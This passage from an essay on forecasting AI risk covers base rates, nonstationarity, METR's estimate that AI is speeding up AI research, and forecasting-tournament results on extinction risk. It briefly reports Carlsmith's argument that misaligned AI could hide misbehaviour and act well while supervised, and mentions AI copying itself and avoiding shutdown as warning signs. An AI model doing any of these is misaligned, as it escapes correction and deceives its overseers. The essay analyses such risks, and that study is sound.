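Thorstad, who rejects the inference that AI would seek power because power is useful, also doubts that AI could improve itself very quickly. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he starts with a presumption that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence. He then argues against a specific step, the assumption that growth in intelligence would keep accelerating. With the presumption alone, his opponents could have replied that extraordinary things sometimes happen.

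One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another is that a single slow input, such as experiments that take months, can hold up everything else. Thorstad also argues that extra computing power brings diminishing gains. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has added only roughly the same amount of playing strength.

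A simple model shows what these objections have to establish. Say that each doubling of AI capability takes m times as much research as the one before, and that each doubling also multiplies the research AI can do in a year by g. Then:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × m ÷ g

Progress speeds up if g is larger than m and slows down if g is smaller. The chip figures imply an m of only about 1.15, because the 18-fold increase took place over about twenty doublings. If AI research were similar, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would not prevent acceleration as long as each doubling made AI at least 20% more productive as a researcher. Thorstad's argument therefore depends on his other two objections, which are reasons to expect a low g.

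People can test this as AI takes over more research. If Thorstad is right, the doublings should not keep getting faster for long. That would weaken the argument about AI catastrophe, because people would have more time to notice and correct mistakes. It would not refute the argument, since Carlsmith's premises do not require rapid self-improvement.

### When the discount is earned

To discount the argument about AI because of past alarms, a critic first needs a class of similar arguments. Religious prophecies and newspaper scares are weak evidence of how often a detailed causal argument survives expert criticism and still turns out wrong. Ehrlich's argument and the World3 model are better comparisons because both contain causal claims that others could examine.

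The critic also has to choose cases by a rule that does not depend on how they turned out, count averted disasters and unresolved cases separately from false alarms, and score each claim as its author made it. The count should include both Ehrlich's failed prediction about metal prices and his correct one about carbon dioxide.

A record of failed alarms should count against a new one only if the failed arguments share a weakness that the new argument also has. The forecasts about population and metals neglected how people would adapt. People adapted to scarce metals because prices rose visibly and they had years to respond. Carlsmith does consider adaptation, and argues that it might fail because AI systems could hide their misbehaviour and competing companies could be reluctant to withdraw them. His argument has the same weakness as the earlier forecasts if he is wrong about this, but if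 he is right, success in adapting to scarce copper and tin is a poor guide to success with AI.

The size of the discount should depend on how much the argument underestimates adaptation. If a critic persuades you that Carlsmith's original 5% estimate uses a probability of failed correction twice as high as it should be, and you leave the other probabilities unchanged, the estimate falls to 2.5%.

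## When the past stops being a guide: nonstationarity

A base rate is useful only while the process that produced the past cases keeps working the same way. Statisticians call a process stationary if the average and spread of its values, and the way each value depends on earlier ones, stay the same over time, even if individual values vary a great deal. Rolls of a die are stationary, so a thousand old rolls are an excellent guide to the next thousand. In a nonstationary process, at least one of these properties changes, so a forecaster can count the past cases correctly and still get the next probability wrong.

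### Changes in level, trend and cause

These invented annual figures illustrate the main ways in which a process can change.

| Process | First three years | Next three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stationary | 10, 11, 9 | 10, 9, 11 |
| Changed level | 10, 11, 9 | 20, 21, 19 |
| Changed trend | 10, 11, 12 | 14, 16, 18 |
| Changed causal structure: unemployment (%) | 5, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Changed causal structure: inflation (%) | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 4, 5 |

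If only the level changes, a no-change forecast makes one large error and then recovers. A change in trend causes more lasting errors. Someone who extrapolated the first three years of that series would forecast 13, 14 and 15, and miss by 1, then 2, then 3.

A change in causal structure is the hardest kind of nonstationarity to notice. Unemployment had been 4% before, with inflation of 3%, so a later unemployment rate of 4% doesn't look unusual, even though it now comes with inflation that rises every year.

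### What "no change" holds constant

A no-change forecast can look like a way to avoid having a theory, but the forecaster still has to decide which feature of the data will stay the same. The revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, according to Benjamin Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* If revenue at the end of 2025 is 100, there are at least three naive forecasts for the end of 2026:

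- hold the level constant: 100
- hold the growth rate constant: 4.7 × 100 = 470
- hold the acceleration constant, so that growth again rises by a factor of 4.7 ÷ 3.2: 6.9 × 100 = 690

Growth was 8-fold a year in the part of 2026 for which Todd had data, faster than all three. The total may have sped up without any company accelerating. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 10-fold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. If two companies start with revenues of 90 and 10 and grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold every year, their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A forecaster who knew this would hold each company's growth rate constant, and would then have to ask how long a company can keep growing 10-fold a year.

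Holding the acceleration constant is especially risky over long periods. Von Foerster's population formula did this, and it gave an infinite population in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a similar dispute over whether the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured in human expert time, will grow faster than exponentially. This disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions.

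If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, it grows about 400-fold over the same period and becomes infinite after 40 months. The first two doublings take 8 months in the first case and 7.6 months in the second, so early data can hardly distinguish them. Measurements are also noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that a new model succeeded half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is compatible with both the old trend and a much faster one.

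When a quantity has grown for years, forecasting that it will stay at today's level means predicting that the growth will stop. Someone who expects AI capabilities to level off needs a reason, just as someone who expects explosive growth does.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation estimated under one government policy can fail when the government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. This is now called the Lucas critique. The inflation figures in the table show how it works. Suppose that inflation follows this rule:

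inflation = expected inflation + (5 − unemployment)

In the first three years people expect inflation of 2%, so a year with 4% unemployment has 3% inflation. A government that looks only at the data concludes that it can permanently lower unemployment by one point if it accepts one more point of inflation. When it holds unemployment at 4%, inflation is 3% in the first year, but people then expect 3%, so inflation rises to 4% the next year and 5% the year after. The earlier relation between unemployment and inflation held only because the government had not tried to exploit it.

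A common illustration is Fort Knox, where the United States stores much of its gold. Nobody has ever robbed it, but an official would be wrong to infer from this that the guards are unnecessary, since they are part of the reason it hasn't been robbed.

Records of AI safety have the same limitation. If AI systems cause little harm while people check their work and restrict what they can do, that is evidence about supervised systems. A company that removes the supervision because of the good record can no longer rely on that record.

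The critique also applies to people who predict disaster without allowing for how others will react, as Ehrlich did with metals.

### Outside the observed range

A model can also fail when nobody's behaviour has changed, simply because a cause has moved beyond the values in the data. Carbon dioxide is an example. With the figures used earlier for 1850 to 1975, the warming it causes is:

warming = 1.8 × log₂(concentration ÷ 285)

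A forecaster in 1975 could have used a straight line instead of the logarithmic formula, with 0.0084°C of warming for each extra part per million of carbon dioxide. Between 285 and 331 parts per million, the whole range observed by then, the two never differ by more than 0.01°C. At 570 parts per million, the logarithmic formula gives 1.8°C of warming and the straight line gives 2.4°C. At 855, they give 2.9°C and 4.8°C. No thermometer record from the period could show which was right. The logarithmic formula is preferable because of the physics of how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation.

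But the physics does not cover everything either. Fildes and Kourentzes thought nobody could reliably estimate effects such as how much carbon dioxide a forest would absorb if the concentration in the air doubled from its level at the time. They also noted that the relation between emissions and temperature might be nearly linear over only part of its range.

A good safety record for AI can also be a poor guide to systems outside the range it covers. On Carlsmith's account, a system with the wrong aims would also behave well while people could catch it, so a longer record with weaker systems would not show how a system that can outwit its supervisors would behave.

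### Three requirements for "this time is different"

If a changed process can invalidate a base rate, anyone who dislikes a base rate can say that the process has changed. Instead of rejecting every such claim, as Green and colleagues were inclined to do, we can require three things of anyone who makes one:

1. They name the driver, meaning the cause that has changed.
2. They provide a measurement that shows the driver outside its past range.
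3. They make a prediction that would fail if the driver did not matter.

The claim that carbon dioxide is warming the planet meets all three. The driver is the gas's concentration, which is far above any level found in ice cores. In 1967 the climate scientists Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the surface but cool the stratosphere, the layer of air that starts roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. A brighter sun would have warmed both. Satellites and weather balloons have since recorded cooling in the stratosphere, and ozone loss explains only part of it.

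The dot-com boom of the late 1990s is a harder test because the people who announced a new era had a real cause to point to. They argued that the internet had changed the economy so much that old ways of valuing shares no longer applied. Executives at the telecommunications company WorldCom said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Commerce Department repeated the figure in 1998. At that rate, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in three years. In the same year, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that traffic was doubling only about once a year, or 8-fold in three years. Traffic was outside its past range, but it was growing far more slowly than investors had heard.

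The new era argument failed the third requirement more clearly. Its supporters pointed to rising share prices, but those rise in any boom, sound or not. A better prediction would have been that companies carrying the traffic would earn large profits. Instead, so many of them laid cable that the price of carrying traffic collapsed and several went bankrupt, including WorldCom. The Nasdaq index, which contained many internet shares, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, even though traffic kept growing. So evidence that a driver has changed is not enough if the link between the driver and the outcome is missing.

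If an argument meets the requirements, the old frequency can no longer override it, but this does not supply a new probability. Something may still have changed even if the argument fails them, because a real change can begin before anyone knows how to measure it. People who say AI progress is about to stall are also claiming that a trend has changed, so they should have to meet the same requirements.

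### AI as a driver of AI research

The AI claim with the best current evidence is that AI systems now do enough AI research to speed up AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated this at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on an index that combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

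Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. They guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is not very firm. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

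Another possibility is that the level changed and the trend did not. METR's chart, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduced in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), shows the annual gain rising from about 15 points to about 29. Suppose the index stood at 100 in October 2025. Several stories then agree about 2026 but not about 2027:

| What happened after October 2025 | October 2026 | October 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
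| Nothing changed | 115 | 130 |
| One-off jump, then the old trend | 129 | 144 |
| New, faster trend | 129 | 158 |
| Gains that nearly double every year | 129 | 185 |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found both a jump and a trend two to three times as fast in its data, and linked them to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Because reasoning models could explain a faster trend, the trend is not in itself evidence that AI is doing the research.

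The table suggests a testable prediction. Suppose AI does a growing share of Anthropic's research while the company's computing power grows as before. If the index is near 144 in October 2027, then AI's contribution matters much less than METR guesses.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, calculated how much more productive AI would have to make researchers to double the pace of overall progress (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra, 2026). More computing power also contributes to progress, and its growth has not sped up, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to increase by a factor of about four to nine.

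Ideas also get harder to find, which was one of Thorstad's reasons to doubt rapid self-improvement. Cotra concludes from this that AI's help has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace, and must now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The agreement is suggestive, but both numbers are rough, and people are not very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up. If the acceleration keeps compounding, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but this is another forecast that holds an acceleration constant.

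The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts after the assessment came out. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had implied a chance of under 4% that a speed-up that large would happen by November 2026. The forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

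Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. One assumes the recent pace continues without further acceleration, and still gives July or September 2027. The methods are less independent than they look, because METR's estimate was the biggest influence on the forecasts and several of the other methods rely on what Anthropic reports about itself. A model that was just badly wrong is also not obviously reliable a year ahead, though its error was to underestimate the pace of progress.

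The evidence against such an early date comes from research that nobody can grade automatically:

- The team behind *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.
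- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.
- METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
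- OpenAI says that its agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models, as Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports.

These results don't contradict METR's estimate. Research can speed up a lot if AI does the engineering while people decide what to try. But to replace those people, AI must also make those decisions well, and the forecast for 2027 assumes that it will soon learn to. The claim that AI is speeding up AI research therefore meets the first two requirements, though with a wide margin of error on the second, and the next year of data can test its prediction. The claim that AI will soon replace human researchers depends on an ability for which the measurements are still poor.

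### Capability and its effects

Even a large change in how fast AI improves need not change how fast it affects society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organizations change.

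Narayanan and Kapoor use drug development as one example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and ask whether better testing or reformed institutions could shorten them. Their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both were transformative.

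On this view, AI capability is nonstationary, but the rate at which society absorbs it is much less so. Records of how long hospitals take to adopt new equipment could therefore remain useful even after records of how fast AI improves no longer are. Experts also seem to expect a delay between capability and adoption. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. This estimate of the delay is unstable, though. The gap between the medians was 69 years, down from 104 in the previous survey, and the wording of a question can move answers by ten to fifteen years.

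How reassuring slow absorption is depends on how the harm would happen. If AI harms people by taking over their jobs or running their hospitals, it can do so only as fast as employers and hospitals adopt it, which leaves time to notice problems. In the scenario in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, AI improves AI inside a few companies that have already adopted it. This doesn't require wide adoption, so the speed at which electricity reached factories is weak evidence of how fast it could happen.

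Slow institutions are also slow to defend themselves. Suppose people find and repair 100 serious software flaws a month. If AI doubles the number they find and repairs continue at the old rate, the backlog grows by 100 a month. AI could also speed up the repairs, but somebody still has to test and install them. Kapoor and colleagues would probably agree with much of this, since they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central.

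Faster progress does not mean that today's systems are already dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 2026 were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect sudden breaks as well as extrapolate trends. They also recommend deciding in advance what would prompt a reassessment, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

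## What forecasters' records on AI show

If past technologies are a poor guide to advanced AI, people could instead defer to those who have forecast other things well. This also relies on a base rate, which is how often those people's past forecasts came true. Philip Tetlock found that some people are consistently better than others at forecasting events a year or two ahead, and called the best of them superforecasters. Most superforecasters think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction this century. How far to defer to them depends on whether their skill carries over to a question so unlike the ones they have answered before.

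### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock works with, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and then debated in mixed groups.

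The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the long-range forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will answer. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these median estimates:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
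| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Four months of discussion barely changed the forecasters' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they looked for evidence that confirmed their views because the outcome could not embarrass them for decades.

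The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, which tests how well people predict each other's forecasts, were less worried than the others. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. But the expert group contained only five people, and being good at predicting other forecasters is different from being good at predicting what AI will do. Superforecasters also had an advantage in the scoring because they were better at predicting each other. Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

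The experts were not typical of their fields either. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement.

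Not all good forecasters agree with the superforecasters. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting site that also has a strong record, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' figure.

The exact numbers are also somewhat suspect, because people are bad at expressing very small probabilities. When the Institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An Institute employee thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, but another commenter replied that it was still unclear how much less.

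### How the forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* breaks down the results by subject. By mid-2025 the Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On AI, the paper covers three tests of language models, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages), as well as the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

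| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so by Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results would give about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results are independent. They are strongly correlated, because better language models improve at mathematics, exams and reading together, so the right ratio is probably much nearer to 4 than to 65.

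Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both subjects the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

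Both groups in the tournament were far more accurate than educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the third percentile of participants. So forecasting skill is real, and it is reasonable to give a superforecaster's estimate more weight than a layperson's guess. But the dispute about AI risk is largely between these two groups, whose scores hardly differ.

### Why a no-change rule won overall

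Individual participants failed to beat either a no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. According to the Institute, these simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

An invented example shows how a no-change rule can win a tournament while failing on AI. Suppose there are 40 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 36 are about unlikely events, none of which happens, and four are about AI milestones, all of which AI reaches. The error on each question is:

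error = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The no-change rule gives every event a probability of 0%. A human forecaster gives each unlikely event 20% and each AI milestone 10%.

| | 36 unlikely events | Four AI milestones | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No-change rule | 36 × 0² = 0 | 4 × 1² = 4 | 4.00 |
| Human forecaster | 36 × 0.2² = 1.44 | 4 × 0.9² = 3.24 | 4.68 |

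The rule has the lower total error even though it could not have done worse on AI. With only 16 unlikely events, the forecaster's total error would have been 3.88, and the forecaster would have won. The ranking depends on the mix of questions, which the organizers chose for other reasons.

So a forecaster's track record has a reference class problem too. Extinction from AI has never happened, so it resembles the unlikely events, where forecasters did well by expecting nothing to happen. But it also depends on how capable AI becomes, and forecasters who expected little progress there were wrong. Sceptics and worried experts can therefore each cite the part of the record that supports their view.

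The best argument for the low estimate is that it is a group median, but the experts' 3% is also a median, so this does not favour either group. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

### Accuracy and views about risk

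The tournament's most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the rest. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because luck affects everyone's score when there are only 38 questions. Luck pulls a measured correlation towards zero:

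measured correlation = true correlation × √(share of variation in scores due to skill)

If skill explained a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as only 0.2. The participants most worried about AI also made especially extreme forecasts only for the long run, Karger and colleagues found. Their short-run forecasts were much like everyone else's, so short-run results can do little to distinguish them from the other participants.

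The scores so far give no reason to favor either 0.38% or 3%, though better data could still reveal a link between accuracy and views about risk. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical and economic questions with short deadlines, and there is little evidence about how well they do on technical subjects or on forecasts that span decades.

The same problem now arises with AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less conventional ones. An AI forecaster's success in forecasting contests would therefore not be enough for its estimate of extinction risk to resolve the dispute.

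### Other forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters had also underestimated AI before the tournament. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. They expected a score of about 13% on MATH by mid-2022, but the best system scored about 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a follow-up for 2023 in which forecasters again underestimated AI.

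*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. So the record does not justify raising every forecast about AI by the same amount.

The 2022 participants may have gone wrong partly because they expected too little investment. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows that the superforecasters expected spending on training a model to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year. The research group Epoch AI used a range of 34% to 91%. Over five years, growth of 11% a year raises spending by about two-thirds, while growth of 34% more than quadruples it.

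Forecasts made after the release of ChatGPT were also too low. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives the experts' median forecasts for AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

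Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). The table gives some of his results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
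| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
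| AI solves a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers surveyed in 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

The revenue forecasts are harder to judge, because later reports put OpenAI's revenue lower than earlier ones did. Revenue is also the only measure on which Todd thinks he may have forecast too high. He predicted $225 billion for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026.

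Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected test scores by adding percentage points, which gives too low a forecast when scores are growing by multiplication. If a score rises from 2% to 4% and then doubles again, it reaches 8%, but adding another two points gives 6%.

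He had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he was partly assessing his own side's forecasts, though he reports his misses. The outcomes he forecast also share a common cause, as the tournament's did, so if AI improves faster than expected, most of them will beat their forecasts together.

However, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

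### How much a capability surprise changes the risk

People who underestimated AI's capabilities did not necessarily underestimate the chance of catastrophe, since harm need not keep pace with capability. We can infer that they did only if their low estimates of that chance depended on slow progress. The Institute's survey after the tournament allows a rough check. The Institute asked participants for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly.

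| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The figures in the first row differ from the tournament's because only some participants answered the survey. If nearly all the risk comes from AGI that arrives by 2070, then:

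chance of extinction = chance of AGI by 2070 × chance of extinction if it arrives

The superforecasters' answers imply a chance of AGI by 2070 of about 0.225 ÷ 1, or 22%, and the experts' imply about 33%. These figures are approximate because the medians of separate questions need not multiply exactly.

If recent progress convinced both groups that AGI will certainly arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate would rise from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters', down from nearly nine times. In proportional terms, most of the disagreement is therefore about what AGI would do.

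An earlier arrival could matter more than this suggests. If AGI arrived in 2030 rather than 2069, there would be less time to prepare and seventy years for something to go wrong before 2100. The superforecasters' estimate triples when the deadline moves from 2100 to 2200, so someone who shared their views and now expected AGI very soon might reasonably go from 0.225% to somewhat above 1%. The benchmark results would give them no reason to go as high as 6%.

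### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts. The Institute found them through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, so they don't represent experts in general.

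The sceptics and the worried group spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and ordinary people had started taking the danger more seriously after GPT-4 was released.

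Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about whether powerful AI will arrive do not seem to explain it either, because the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

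The two groups disagreed mainly about what effects advanced AI would have, and how soon. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics tended to think that killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and that society would respond to the danger better than the worried group expected. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%.

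Both groups also reasoned from the past. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. The worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived, the same comparison that produced the highest figures in Freitas-Groff's survey of reference classes. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in forecasting.

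The Institute asked both groups to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Questions about economic effects and many measures of AI capability were poor candidates, which is another reason not to infer much about catastrophe from faster progress on benchmarks. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

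That is a small reduction, but a test can change someone's estimate a lot only if the result would surprise them. The Institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If the sign appears, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.4%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 1%, as it must be for anyone whose probabilities are consistent.

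The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory had. The worried group said they would be less worried if AI progressed for years without showing such abilities.

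## Short verification windows and tests of a mechanism's parts

The worried participants should need more or fewer years without dangerous AI abilities to be reassured, depending on how large a danger they expect and when they expect it to begin. Forecasters can compare predictions with outcomes only over the verification window, the period for which outcomes are known. When that window is short, they often can't tell a correct theory from a wrong one, even if everyone agrees on the data.

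### Detecting a real trend

Suppose the planet really is warming by 0.02°C a year, and natural variation moves each year's temperature above or below that line by about 0.1°C. If a researcher fits a straight line to n years of readings, the slope will typically be wrong by about one standard error:

standard error = 0.1 × √(12 ÷ (n × (n² − 1)))

| Length of record | Standard error (°C a year) | Trend in standard errors | Trend in standard errors, correlated years |
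| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 0.032 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 years | 0.011 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 20 years | 0.004 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between one year's deviation and the next year's. A warm ocean can keep several years in a row warm, and those years provide less evidence than the same number of independent years.

Researchers usually want a trend of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. If years were independent, more than half of all ten-year records would fall short of that, although the trend is real. About one record in 29 would slope downwards, or one in 11 with the correlation between years. So a decade without warming is weak evidence against a trend of this size. Two decades would be strong evidence, because doubling the record adds readings and spreads them further apart, which cuts the standard error by a factor of about 2.8.

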